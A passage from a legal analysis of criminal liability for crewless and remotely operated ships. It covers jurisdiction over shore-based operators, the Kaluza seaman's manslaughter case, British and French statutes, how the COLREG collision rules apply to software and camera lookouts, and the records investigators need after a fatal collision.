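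Ireland's difficulty is that the supervisor is physically in another country. Stępień and Rivera León (2025), in *Law Enforcement in Autonomous Shipping*, call it a paradox that the coastal state can reach the consequence of a person's conduct but not the person. Ireland can detain the ship, which puts pressure on the owner but has little effect on an employee abroad.

A coastal state also needs a statute that uses the power international law gives it. In 1876 English judges quashed the manslaughter conviction of Ferdinand Keyn, the German captain of the Franconia, which had sunk a British steamer within three miles of Dover. They held, by seven votes to six, that English criminal courts had no power over a foreigner on a foreign ship in those waters. Parliament gave the courts that power in 1878. Prosecuting a foreign national for such an offence still requires a minister's consent, according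 to *Remote Controlled and Autonomous Shipping* by Soyer, Tettenborn and Leloudas, a Swansea University study of English law as of 2021.

### Proposals to follow the control room

Petrig (2021) argues that automation changes how, when and where people take part in running a ship, and that this unsettles the UNCLOS rules on maritime crime, especially those on jurisdiction. Stępień and Rivera León suggest several replacements. Jurisdiction could go to the state where the control room is located, or to the state where the company that owns the room is registered. It could be "dynamic or fluid", going to whichever state is best placed to enforce the law. Or a treaty could treat the shore staff as if they had been in the coastal state's waters, and support this with duties of extradition and mutual assistance.

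For criminal cases, the control room's location is the most practical of these tests. Local police can interview the operator and secure the logs on the day of the accident, without a request through diplomatic channels. But owners choose where to put control rooms. Stępień and Rivera León warn of an "autonomous flag of convenience", a registry that attracts substandard autonomous ships, and lenient countries could attract control rooms in the same way. Control of a ship may also pass between centres in different countries during a voyage, so an accident during the handover would involve both countries.

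A rule that gives jurisdiction to whichever state turns out to be best placed might work for inspections, but it is poorly suited to criminal trials. People should be able to find out in advance whose criminal law applies to them.

The other approach keeps the flag state in charge and has it make agreements. Halog and Margat discuss a bilateral treaty under which the control-room state lets the flag state into its territory, and also discuss delegating all of the flag state's duties. They object that consent can be withdrawn, and that delegation would leave the flag state with a crewless ship and a control room that someone else supervises. The "genuine link" that UNCLOS requires between a ship and its flag would then be almost fictitious.

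The simplest way to fix article 97 would be to add the control-room state to the two states that may already prosecute. This would keep the protection against arrest in a random port, but it would need a treaty amendment or new protocol, which could take many years.

### The Deepwater Horizon prosecution

Even when a state clearly has jurisdiction, it still needs an offence that covers the accused. In the United States the obvious charge is seaman's manslaughter (18 U.S.C. 1115), which requires only ordinary negligence and carries up to ten years in prison. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, examined whom the offence covers in *United States v. Kaluza* (2015).

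The statute covers three groups. The first, and the only one at issue in Kaluza, is "Every captain, engineer, pilot, or other person employed on any steamboat or vessel" whose "misconduct, negligence, or inattention to his duties on such vessel" causes a death. The second is owners, charterers, inspectors and other public officers, and the third is certain executives of corporate owners.

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well blew out about 48 miles off Louisiana. The explosions killed eleven men on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig that held its position with thrusters. Both sides accepted that the rig was a vessel. Its owner, Transocean, supplied the marine crew, including the master. BP, the oil company that had chartered the rig, had seven employees aboard. The two most senior, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, were "well site leaders" who directed the drilling in alternating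 12-hour shifts.

Their duties included judging pressure tests that would show whether the cement at the bottom had sealed the well. According to the indictment, they saw repeated signs that the well was not secure, accepted a nonsensical explanation, did not phone the engineers ashore and declared the test a success. Prosecutors brought 23 counts, 11 of them for seaman's manslaughter. The trial judge dismissed those 11, ruling that the statute did not cover the two men, and the government appealed.

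The government argued that the words plainly covered Kaluza and Vidrine because they were persons employed on a vessel. The judges replied that if "other person" meant everyone who worked aboard, Congress would not have needed to list captains, engineers and pilots. They found the phrase ambiguous because it could reasonably mean either everyone who worked aboard or a smaller group.

To resolve the ambiguity, the court used a rule of interpretation called *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to those listed. The court then had to decide what captains, engineers and pilots have in common. The government suggested that all of them work in the service of the vessel, but the court thought this would include a nanny employed by the operator. The government also suggested that all have authority over the vessel's safety,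 which the court thought would include an armed guard against pirates. A third suggestion, responsibility for "operation, equipment, or navigation", had "some appeal", but the court thought it missed the link with transport.

The Fifth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the class consists of people responsible for the "marine operations, maintenance, or navigation of the vessel", the functions that make it work as a means of transport. Kaluza and Vidrine fell outside the class because they were responsible for a well.

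The statute's history supported the same conclusion, though less clearly. Congress passed the original version in 1838, after a run of steamboat collisions and boiler explosions. The first Senate draft covered people "employed in navigating" a steamboat, but the Senate later removed that phrase. The government argued that the removal showed Congress had rejected any limit to navigation. The court answered that the class it had defined covered more than navigation. It also found that nearly all past prosecutions of the first group had been of captains, pilots, engineers and others with similar duties.

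Finally, the judges relied on the rule of lenity, under which a court resolves any remaining ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They conceded that the government's arguments "have purchase", but thought that applying a steamboat statute to offshore drilling was close to "a bridge too far". Prosecutors later dropped the ordinary manslaughter counts. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same charge in 2016.

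### Navigating a vessel without being on it

Kaluza and Vidrine were aboard but had no part in navigation. Someone who steers a ship from a desk is responsible for its navigation, and a chief engineer ashore for its maintenance, so both do the kind of work the court had in mind. But neither is aboard, and the statute covers "other" persons only if they are employed "on" a vessel. In examining the ordinary meaning of each word, the court quoted a dictionary that defines "on" as a position above and in contact with something. It did not have to apply that definition to anyone ashore, but a defence lawyer would ask the next court to do so.

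Prosecutors could reply that the 1838 text covered people "employed on board of" a steamboat, and that Congress shortened this to "employed on" in 1871. Perhaps a person can be employed on a ship without being aboard, the way an architect is employed on a building. But the Fifth Circuit called the 1871 changes minor, and nobody in 1871 was thinking of remote control.

Charging the accused as a captain or a pilot would be better. The court's dictionary defines a captain as the commander of any kind of vessel, and a pilot as a person who steers or directs the course of a ship. Neither definition requires the person to be aboard, although the definition of a pilot also mentions the specialist who boards a ship near port. If "employed on any steamboat or vessel" qualifies only "other person", the statute covers a captain ashore by title alone. But the negligence must concern "duties on such vessel",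 and that phrase applies to everyone the statute lists.

A master ashore is thus more exposed than a remote operator without command. A court that followed Kaluza closely would probably dismiss the charge against the operator. Prosecutors could still bring ordinary involuntary manslaughter, which has no list of job titles but requires more serious fault. The dispute over the word "on" would therefore determine how much carelessness prosecutors had to prove.

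The ship's location also matters. The Deepwater Horizon flew a foreign flag and lay outside territorial waters. The trial judge applied the seaman's manslaughter statute through a law that extends federal jurisdiction to certain installations attached to the seabed, and the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether that was correct. A foreign cargo ship passing the same spot is not attached to the seabed, so the statute probably would not apply to a death it caused there.

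### Masters and seamen in British law

Britain's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 also does not clearly cover every operator ashore. Section 313 defines a master as including every person, except a pilot, who has command or charge of a ship. The definition does not require the master to be aboard, but a seaman must be employed or engaged in any capacity "on board any ship". An operator who works under a master ashore has neither command of the ship nor a job on board, though an operator alone at the desk could perhaps be said to have "charge" of it.

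The main endangerment offences are in section 58, which applies to the master of a British ship and to any seaman employed in it. It applies to masters and seamen of foreign ships only in a British port or in British waters on the way to or from one. Section 58(2) punishes conduct that endangers ships or people and is deliberate, negligent or due to drink. The accused must have been "on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity" at the time. Soyer and colleagues apply this requirement to an imaginary container ship sailing from Hull to Plymouth, controlled from a centre in Swansea. They call it "a big stretch" to say that the operator is in the ship's vicinity, which seems right.

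Section 58(4), which deals with neglect of duty, does not require presence aboard. Soyer and colleagues think it would probably catch the person in command at the centre, as master, but might well miss a subordinate. If a subordinate operator ignores an alert while the master is properly asleep, the section may therefore cover only the master, who did nothing wrong. Section 98, on dangerously unsafe ships, does not require presence aboard either, and it applies to owners as well as masters.

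The definitions also affect jurisdiction. Soyer and colleagues explain that English courts can try British citizens for offences under the Act committed anywhere, but can try other people only for offences committed aboard British ships. A separate provision covers acts anywhere by seamen employed on a British ship. If a Polish operator in Norway ran a British ship into a trawler on the high seas, Article 97 would allow Britain to prosecute as the flag state. But the operator would not be British or aboard the ship, and might not count as a seaman. Britain could therefore have the right to prosecute under international law but lack a statute that lets it do so.

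In England, as in the United States, the general law of homicide depends less on the defendant's job title than the maritime offences do. If the English courts have jurisdiction over the conduct and the death, a prosecutor can charge a remote operator with gross negligence manslaughter without showing that the operator was a master or a seaman. The maritime offences still matter because they can cover conduct that does not amount to gross negligence manslaughter.

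### Countries that have legislated

A French ordinance of 13 October 2021 created a legal category for small uncrewed craft, called "maritime drones", separate from ships. It also set up an experimental regime for autonomous ships, according to a record published by the French maritime authorities (mer.gouv.fr, 2023). The drones are craft below 100 gross tonnage, according to IGEDD's *Navigation d'engins flottants de surface maritime ou sous-marins autonomes*, a report by French government inspectors. The inspectors found many trials with drones but few with autonomous ships, in which shipowners had shown little interest.

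Creating a legal category for a craft does not determine who is responsible for it. The inspectors thought that remote operation raised a legal question about what a ship's captain is, and they wanted the government to clarify responsibilities. France is still adding detailed rules. A decree of 22 May 2024 governs the operation of maritime drones. The French government's *Order issued pursuant to Decree No 2024-461 of 22 May 2024* (2025), which France notified to the European Commission in December 2025, is a further text under that decree. A French decree can create only minor offences punishable by fines, since imprisonment requires a statute.

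French prosecutors can charge a death under the Penal Code's broader offence of involuntary homicide, which applies to anyone whose carelessness or breach of a safety duty causes a death, subject to rules on how serious the fault must be. A remote operator can commit this offence without being a captain, a seafarer or aboard a ship. The uncertainty about who is captain matters more for maritime offences that apply specifically to captains.

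South Korea has had a statute promoting autonomous ships since January 2025, and Norway has allowed jobs to move ashore by approving individual ships, but an operator can learn little from either about the risk of prison. To assess that risk, a lawyer in Seoul, Oslo, Copenhagen, Brussels or Tokyo has to read the penal provisions and find out whether they define the offender by command, occupation or presence on board. The lawyer should also check whether an approved ship's exemption removes the duty whose breach is an offence.

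### Stretching old words or passing new ones

Courts apply old criminal statutes to new technology. In 1997 Britain's highest court held that silent telephone calls could amount to inflicting "bodily harm" under an 1861 Act if they caused psychiatric illness. A court should likewise readily accept that a person in Swansea is the master of a ship off Plymouth, because "master" describes a role that the person is performing. But "on board" and "in its immediate vicinity" require the person to be on or near the ship, and someone in Swansea is not, whatever technology they use to supervise it.

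Courts read criminal statutes narrowly because people are entitled to fair warning of what is criminal and because elected legislatures should decide whom to punish. This makes the second kind of stretch even less likely. Two weeks before Kaluza, the US Supreme Court threw out a fishing captain's conviction for destroying evidence because a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law about records. The Fifth Circuit cited that decision in the final footnote of Kaluza.

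Stretching can also produce different answers in different countries. AlphaGalileo's *When an Autonomous Ship Spills Oil, Who Is Legally Protected?* describes Şar's study of a convention on liability for oil pollution. The convention lists people who are protected from claims, but remote operators are not among them. Şar warns that if national courts have to decide whether "crew" or "pilot" includes remote operators, an operator could be safe from a negligence claim in one country and personally liable in another. If an operator defeats a civil claim by persuading the court that remote staff are crew, a prosecutor may later cite that judgment against the same operator.

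Soyer and colleagues think the criminal provisions of the British Act need no general overhaul, but they recommend offences tailored to how a control centre divides its duties. At a minimum, Parliament could make two short amendments, extending "seaman" to anyone who operates a ship's functions remotely and dropping section 58(2)'s requirement that such a person be near the ship. Congress could cover people employed "on, or in the remote operation of," a vessel.

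Legislators have a reason to make this check before the first death, because American and European law both forbid punishing people under a criminal statute that did not exist when they acted. Likewise, Parliament's 1878 Act did not restore Captain Keyn's conviction.

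## Measuring conduct against the collision rules

Once a prosecutor has a defendant whom the law can reach, the court needs to know what the ship should have done. After a collision, it will usually start with the collision regulations (COLREG), the 1972 international rules on lookout, speed and avoiding action. Deck officers study these rules for their licences, and judges have interpreted them and earlier versions since the nineteenth century.

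COLREG covers any watercraft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022) reads this as broad enough to include a MASS, though some commentators disagree. Carey (2017), in *All Hands off Deck?*, found wide acceptance that crewless craft are legally ships, and noted that they would otherwise need an entirely new body of maritime law. A MASS therefore has the same duties as any other ship, although the drafters wrote those duties with people in mind.

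### The main rules and how a machine might follow them

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing", and by any other available means that suit the conditions. In many fatal cases, this rule alone is enough to judge the conduct. For example, when the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker in the North Sea in 2025, nobody disputed which ship should have kept clear.

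Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which the ship can take effective action to avoid a collision and stop within an appropriate distance. It lists factors such as visibility, traffic and how well the ship handles, but gives no figure in knots. Software can calculate a stopping distance better than a tired officer can. But to choose a safe speed, it also needs a reliable estimate of how far away its sensors could detect a small boat at that moment, which is difficult to get in rain or with salt on the camera lens.

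Under Rule 7, there is a risk of collision if another ship is approaching and its compass bearing hardly changes. If there is any doubt, the ship must assume that the risk exists. Computers are good at measuring bearings, but "any doubt" is awkward to program because detection software produces probabilities, and an engineer has to choose what probability counts as doubt.

Under Rule 8, avoiding action should come in ample time and be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. A series of small course changes is bad practice because nobody else can tell what the ship is doing. Software can easily make a large turn, but designers have to require one, because a program that minimises fuel or delay will tend to choose the smallest turn that avoids a collision.

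Rules 13 to 18 determine who gives way when ships can see each other:

- An overtaking ship keeps clear of the ship it is overtaking (Rule 13).
- Two power-driven ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard, which is to the right (Rule 14).
- When two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way (Rule 15).
- The ship that gives way must act early and substantially (Rule 16), while the other, the "stand-on" ship, initially holds its course and speed (Rule 17).
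- A power-driven ship generally gives way to sailing vessels, to boats engaged in fishing and to ships that cannot manoeuvre properly (Rule 18).

Rules 13 to 15 depend mostly on geometry, which suits a computer with accurate positions. Rule 18 also requires the computer to recognise what the other vessel is doing. A trawler with its nets out has priority over a container ship even when it approaches from the port side, but it loses that priority when it is heading home. By day, the visible difference may be two small black cones on a mast, and the crew may have forgotten to take them down.

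In fog, when ships cannot see each other, Rule 19 replaces this system. Neither ship has priority, and one that detects another by radar alone must assess the risk and, if necessary, take avoiding action in ample time.

### A crossing encounter, minute by minute

On a clear night, a crewless container ship is heading north at 12 knots. A conventional coaster (a small cargo ship), ahead and to starboard, is heading west at the same speed. At 02:00 each is four nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide at 02:20.

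| Time | Distance apart | Container ship (gives way) | Coaster (stands on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 5.7 miles | Keeps a lookout and checks whether the coaster's bearing is changing | Does the same |
| 02:08 | 3.4 miles | Should turn well to starboard and pass behind the coaster | Must hold course and speed |
| 02:12 | 2.3 miles | Must still give way, and is now late | May act, and should sound at least five short blasts to signal doubt |
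| 02:18 | 0.6 miles | Must still do whatever it can | Must take whatever action will best help to avoid a collision |

The distances follow from the speeds, but the times at which the duties change are matters of judgement. Rule 15 applies once there is a risk of collision, and COLREG does not specify the distance at which that risk begins. Until then the coaster is free to alter course, but afterwards it has to be predictable so that the container ship can plan around it.

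The coaster may act once it "becomes apparent" that the container ship is not taking appropriate action. It should then avoid turning to port, because the container ship might finally turn to starboard and the two would be turning towards each other. The coaster must act once the container ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a 180-metre ship to travel about 810 metres forward while turning through a right angle. At 02:18 the crossing point is only about 740 metres ahead, so a ship that only just meets the standard could not rely on turning to avoid the collision.

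If the ships collide, people on both sides may have broken the rules. The container ship's failure is more serious, but the coaster's officer cannot hold course until impact and then rely on the coaster having been the stand-on ship. If the roles were reversed, the autonomous ship would have to hold its course, predict whether a human officer was about to turn, and take avoiding action at the right moment if the officer did not.

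### Cameras and microphones as a lookout

The argument for a machine lookout is that equipment should satisfy a rule if it does the job the rule assigns to people at least as well as they do. Carey applies this idea of functional equivalence to crewless ships, asking whether they can supply the equivalents of a crew, a master and a pilot, and warns that they may be unable to comply with COLREG.

The wording of Rule 5 gives some support to the view that cameras and remote operators can keep a proper lookout. It places the duty on the vessel, doesn't specify whose sight and hearing must be used, and gives the lookout's purpose as a full appraisal of the situation. Cameras can cover every direction at once and don't get distracted. An operator ashore who watches a live feed is also using sight, though the camera's resolution and any delay on the link limit what that person can see.

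The objection is that the drafters required sight and hearing as well as other means so that instruments would add to human senses, not replace them. Marine Link reports that when the US Congress enacted its version of the rules for inland waters, the accompanying explanation said that electronic observations such as radar were no substitute for visual ones. American courts have held that ships are "in sight" of each other only when a human eye can see one from the other. A court could distinguish a camera from radar because a person can look at a camera's image, but that argument is harder to make when no one does.

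COLREG also has no general procedure for approving equivalents. It allows exemptions for ships of special construction or purpose, but only from rules on lights, shapes and sound-signalling equipment. A flag state can therefore certify a camera system as safe but have no clear power to declare that it satisfies Rule 5.

Hearing has had less attention. A microphone on a crewless ship has to pick out a whistle from wind and engine noise, and software then has to recognise, for example, that one short blast means a ship is turning to starboard. The system may also need to detect shouting, because the person in greatest danger may be in a rowing boat with no whistle or radio. Marine Link notes that US courts have consistently treated a failure to use sound signals properly, or to answer the radio, as a basis for liability, and that nobody yet knows whether speech and sound recognition will be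 good enough.

If courts accept cameras as sight, two ships could collide even though each is following the rules that appear to apply to it. An infrared camera on the container ship might detect the coaster through mist while the coaster's officer has only a radar echo. The container ship's software would treat the ships as in sight of each other and predict that the coaster will hold its course, but the coaster's officer would apply Rule 19 and might turn. Software would be safer if it treated ships as "in sight" only when a person on either bridge could also see the other ship, even if that left some of the camera's capability unused.

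Whether a machine can be a lookout greatly affects staffing. An operator supervising three ships cannot personally keep the constant lookout by sight and hearing that Rule 5 requires for each of them. The MASS Code permits remote operators to keep a watch from ashore (II/14.3.1) and recommends designing their duties to keep them attentive (II/14.3.4). But for much of the time a machine would be the lookout on at least two of the three ships, so the arrangement is lawful only if Rule 5 allows a machine to fill that role.

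If a court rejected functional equivalence entirely, a crewless ship with no person watching its cameras would breach Rule 5 from the moment it left port. That would be a serious problem for the industry, but a weak basis for convicting anyone of causing a death. If the cameras detected a fishing boat and the software then turned the ship the wrong way, the lack of a human lookout may not have caused the collision, and the prosecution would do better to concentrate on the turn.

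### Seamanlike judgement

Rule 2 limits how far anyone can rely on the other rules. Under its first part, following the other rules does not excuse a ship, its owner, master or crew for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances. The second part requires attention to special circumstances that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

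An officer may depart from Rule 15 only when there is immediate danger and departing from the rule is necessary to avoid it. It is not enough that another course seems more convenient or that the other ship will probably move.

Software can follow part of Rule 2, because a designer can program an emergency mode that overrides the ordinary priorities when a collision is close. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built such a mode for a simulated ship. It predicts everywhere the other vessel could go, given limits on that vessel's speed and acceleration, and switches to a last-minute manoeuvre when a collision becomes likely. In that mode the duty to avoid the collision takes priority over the duty to hold course.

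Ordinary seamanship is harder to reduce to rules. An experienced officer may slow down near a cluster of dinghies because children might be sailing them, or give extra room to a fishing boat whose crew are all looking down at the nets. No rule mentions either situation. A designer can add such situations to the software once somebody has thought of them, and a modern AI model may recognise some that nobody listed. But a court would compare the ship's conduct with what a competent seafarer would have done in the circumstances, and a company that chose to sail without a seafarer could not easily excuse itself by saying that the software had no rule for the situation.

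### What the MASS Code requires

IMO's MASS Code makes no exception to these rules for autonomous ships. For planning their operations, it assumes that a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships (II/8.1.1), and it calls for compliance with COLREG and the navigation rules in SOLAS, IMO's main safety treaty (III/16.2). Other vessels therefore do not have to give way to a ship just because it has no crew. An owner also cannot obtain priority under Rule 18 by claiming that a crewless ship is "not under command", since that status is for vessels that cannot manoeuvre as required because of some exceptional circumstance.

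A common plan for when the data link fails is for the ship to stop. But a ship drifting with a working engine is still under way under COLREG, and must still keep out of the way of others when the rules say so. If it cannot manoeuvre, it should show the signals for a vessel not under command, which at night are two red lights, one above the other. A fallback state that stops the ship but neither shows the right lights nor lets it move aside leaves an obstacle that other vessels may not see at night.

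The Code treats awareness of the surroundings and collision avoidance as separate functions. An autonomous navigation system should continuously monitor the information it needs, analyse the present situation and predict how it will develop (III/16.4.2). It should also ensure that there is a means of complying with COLREG (III/16.4.3). Under the three expected performances for this second provision, decisions to change course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits, they should be based on an assessment of risk, and avoiding one collision should not create another intolerable risk.

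None of the three specifies a distance or a time. Yet under the general terms of part III, a ship counts as meeting a requirement if its design meets all the expected performances attached to that requirement. A certificate is therefore evidence that the flag state was satisfied with the ship's means of complying with COLREG, but it cannot prove that the ship complied on the night of the collision. A flag state can agree to waive chapters in part III, but not COLREG, which is a treaty that applies independently of the Code.

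### Whether IMO will amend the rules

IMO concluded in its review of existing treaties that autonomous ships could cause "distortion or a lack of clarity" in COLREG. Marine Link reports that IMO favoured equivalences or interpretations for automated ships with seafarers aboard, and amendments for ships without them. IMO also wanted to keep as much of the current text as possible. Marine Link doubts that using equivalences or interpretations for ships with seafarers aboard has a sound legal basis, for the same reason that a flag state struggles to approve a camera as a lookout.

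No amendment has followed so far, and IMO's record of the Maritime Safety Committee's May 2026 discussion of MASS contains no decision to change COLREG. The committee brought in six sub-committees, including the one for navigation, to help with the mandatory code, but left the specific requests to its December session. The next steps in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) include a possible new chapter of SOLAS but nothing about COLREG. A mandatory MASS Code could therefore take effect in 2032 with the 1972 wording of Rule 5 unchanged.

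Marine Link suggests giving autonomous ships their own lights, shapes and sound signals, and a marker in the automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their position and course. Other crews would then know that nobody aboard could answer a shout. This seems worthwhile, but it could tempt people to test how the ship reacts, or to assume that it will always get out of the way. Marine Link also suggests an annex of technical requirements, including detection ranges and decision points for avoiding action. The annex would help engineers, but it would help courts less than it appears to, because a distance that is generous for a coaster may be far too short for a loaded tanker.

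### Testing software against rules with few numbers

If the container ship in the earlier crossing encounter turns 40 degrees to starboard at 02:08, it will pass about 1.2 miles from the coaster, ignoring the time it takes to turn. If it makes the same turn at 02:14, the gap will be about 0.6 miles.

COLREG requires ships to pass at a "safe distance" but does not define one. A tester could defensibly set the minimum at half a mile, which would pass both turns, or at a mile, which would fail the second. A test that measures only passing distance would also pass a ship that reached the same position through ten turns of four degrees, although Rule 8 discourages such a series of small turns.

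Krasowski and Althoff translated the collision rules into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and what must hold until something else happens. They then trained a ship's controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, their system removed every action that would break the translated rules before the controller chose one.

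In simulated encounters, the controller with the filter always complied with the collision rules and never collided, either during training or afterwards. Controllers without the filter often broke the rules and collided even after training, including ones whose rewards took the rules into account. This is good evidence that using a filter to guarantee compliance works better than relying on rewards to encourage it.

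However, the guarantee covers only a small part of what happens at sea. The tests involved one other power-driven vessel in open water, with no obstacles and perfect knowledge of that vessel's position and movement. The researchers took safe speed to be set by the simulated ship's limits, so the tests did not include the judgement about fog and traffic that Rule 6 requires. The controller also complied with a translation of the rules, with thresholds the researchers had to choose, whereas a court would apply the original rules.

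Krasowski and Althoff considered only encounters between two ships because COLREG does not resolve the conflicts that can arise with a third. A ship may have to hold its course for one vessel while giving way to another, and no rule ranks the two duties. Human officers deal with this under Rule 2, usually by acting early enough to prevent the conflict. Krasowski and Althoff think regulators must address the problem before autonomous vessels can enter commercial service. That may be too demanding, since people have coped with the problem for decades, but nobody can prove full compliance in crowded water while these conflicts remain unresolved.

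In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) trained software to steer a simulated 320-metre tanker. They tested it in encounters with single ships from all directions, then in 18 multi-ship problems that researchers have used as a standard test since 1987. They report that the tanker reached its destination, avoided collisions and obeyed the collision rules (COLREG) in every case. But following those rules was only part of what the software was rewarded for, so good behaviour in the tests does not guarantee it elsewhere. The simulation also had no wind, waves or current.

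The tested software learns about other ships from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which is compulsory only for vessels above certain sizes. A rowing boat normally doesn't carry it, so software that avoids every ship in such a test could still run one down. A prosecutor should ask which kinds of vessel the tests included before accepting the pass rate as evidence of care.

Sea trials can fill some of these gaps. IMO reports that Japan has told its committee about trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres. Trials show how the equipment performs with real weather and crews, but dangerous encounters are rare and nobody can responsibly stage many of them, so most of the evidence on close calls will still come from simulation.

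### What a breach proves

In Britain, breaking COLREG can be a crime even if nobody is hurt. The rules apply through regulations made in 1996, according to *MSN 1781 MF Amendment 3*, a government notice to shipping. If a ship breaks them, the owner, the master and "any person for the time being responsible for the conduct of the vessel" each commit an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Anyone charged has a defence if they show that they took all reasonable precautions to avoid committing the offence.

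The third category matters most for remote operation. Unlike the endangerment offence in section 58(2) of the Merchant Shipping Act, it does not require the person to be on board or near the ship. It also does not require the person to be a "seaman". An operator in Swansea steering a ship off Plymouth clearly falls within it. An operator only supervising the software probably does too, although a defence lawyer could argue that the software was conducting the vessel. Even if that argument succeeded, the master and owner could still be prosecuted. The limits on trying foreigners for what they did abroad still apply.

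The prosecution would usually have to begin by proving that a particular person was careless, but the defence reverses that position. If the software fails to give way, the master would have to show something like an approved system used within its limits, a proper watch and no ignored alerts. The owner would have to show careful testing, maintenance and staffing. The company that wrote the software is not on the list unless it also owned the ship or was responsible for its conduct.

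The owner of an uncrewed survey boat a few metres long might also argue that it was neither a ship nor a watercraft. In 2005 the Court of Appeal quashed a jet ski rider's conviction under section 58 because a jet ski was not a sea-going ship. The government extended the 1996 regulations to "watercraft" only through an order made in 2023. A prosecutor should therefore check the definitions before bringing a charge.

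In the United States, breaking the international collision rules normally brings a civil penalty, but the breach can be powerful evidence in other proceedings. Under a Supreme Court decision from the 1870s, a ship that broke a rule meant to prevent collisions must show in a civil case that its breach could not have contributed to the accident. A criminal court cannot shift the burden of proving causation to the defendant. This matters when the breach may have been irrelevant, since a missing light, for example, is unlikely to have caused a collision at noon.

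Seaman's manslaughter requires only ordinary negligence, so showing that the accused clearly breached the collision rules and that the breach caused a death may be most of what prosecutors must prove. English gross negligence manslaughter requires much more. Prosecutors cannot avoid this higher standard by treating the COLREG offence as the "unlawful act" in the other main form of involuntary manslaughter, because English courts have held since 1937 that an act that is criminal only because someone did it carelessly is not enough.

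A defendant may also have a good reason for the breach. An officer who turned the "wrong" way to avoid immediate danger may have done what Rule 2 required, even if the turn failed. Conversely, software that gave way to the correct ship, at a distance its designers had tested, could still have been running its own ship too fast for a harbour full of dinghies.

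## Reconstructing events and testing whether anyone could have intervened

A person who breaks the collision rules, or neglects the duty to be ready to take over from the software, is criminally responsible for a death only if the breach helped to cause it. English judges applied this principle long before automation. In 1847 a man called Dalloway was tried for manslaughter. He had left the reins lying on his horse's back, and his cart killed a small child who had run into the road a few yards ahead. The judge told the jury to convict if Dalloway could have saved the child by using the reins and otherwise to acquit, and the jury acquitted him.

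The same test applies to a remote operator who was on a private phone call when the ship hit someone. To prove that an attentive operator would have prevented the death, prosecutors need a precise record of the last few minutes before the collision and good evidence of how quickly people can respond.

### The records to secure

On a conventional ship, investigators can find much of the evidence in the voyage data recorder, the equivalent of an aircraft's black box. With a MASS, they may have to collect it from the ship, the remote operations centre and a software company's servers.

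| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Voyage data recorder | The ship's position, speed and heading, the radar picture, and orders to the rudder and engine | Its microphones are on the bridge, where there may have been nobody to record |
| Raw data from cameras, radar and microphones | When the victim's boat first became detectable | The company may have kept only the software's summary, because video takes up so much space |
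| The software's decisions | What it detected, how it classified the object and which manoeuvres it considered | An update may have replaced the version that was running |
| Commands sent and received | Whether an operator's order reached the ship, and when | The clocks ashore and on board may disagree |
| Alerts | When each one sounded, at which desk, and who acknowledged it | A click proves that somebody silenced an alert, but not that they understood it |
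| Screens and sound in the control room | What the operator could see and hear | A replay may include windows that the operator did not have open |

If the operator had one minute to act, a fifteen-second difference between the clocks used for two logs could decide the case. Investigators can align the clocks by matching events that appear in both logs, such as a command and the ship's confirmation of it.

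The software is evidence too. An expert who has the exact version, its settings and the raw sensor data can rerun the last ten minutes and see whether the software again fails to detect the boat. The expert can then change one setting, such as the threshold for raising an alert, and measure how much earlier the warning would have come. If the company has overwritten the original version, any rerun will test a different program from the one the ship was using.

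### The MASS Code's rules on records

Under II/9.10 of IMO's MASS Code, logs should contain enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. The logs should be kept for at least 30 days. Data on board should be protected during an accident and retrievable afterwards. IMO's rules on voyage data recorders, which normally cover cargo ships of 3,000 gross tonnage and above, should apply to every MASS.

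Under III/18.2.2, the remote operations centre should keep the data and information "used, produced, sent or received" in reliable and tamper-proof storage.

A company that did all this conscientiously would give investigators far more information than they get from most accidents today. But the drafters had safety analysis in mind, and a prosecutor could face several problems.

Keeping recordings for thirty days may not be enough. If a crewless ship runs down a kayak at night, perhaps nobody will notice, and the body may come ashore five weeks later. By then the company may have deleted the video in good faith. Requests for evidence from another country often take months. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime can help, because it also covers electronic evidence of other crimes. One member country can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request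 goes through, but it has to ask before the data is deleted.

The Code also gives police and prosecutors no right to the logs. II/9.10.5 provides for access by the flag state and "other marine investigation authorities", so a prosecutor needs a warrant or some other power under national law. The company holding the logs may be a suspect. IMO's guidelines on voyage data recorders, which the Code cites, treat the shipowner as the owner of the recorder and its information.

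Another weak point is that II/9.10 requires only "appropriate" detail. One company might store every camera frame and every probability the software calculated, while another stores only a line of text with the time of detection. The second log would not show whether the software had tentatively identified the boat two minutes earlier. II/9.10 also does not mention screens, voices in the control room or software versions. III/18.2.2 is arguably wide enough to cover what was on the screens, since the operator "used" that information. But a flag state can waive that chapter, which is the only one that requires tamper-proof storage, though it would have little reason to waive it for a ship that someone actually operates from shore.

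Flag states could fix most of these problems through the conditions they attach to a ship's approval. The most useful condition would require systems ashore and on board to automatically lock their data against deletion whenever the ship records an impact, an emergency manoeuvre or a close pass.

### What safety investigators can hand over

Safety investigators often reach the evidence first, and people tend to speak more freely to them than to the police. British law restricts both the disclosure of what they collect and the use of their reports. A court can order disclosure, but it has to weigh the interests of justice against the harm to future safety investigations.

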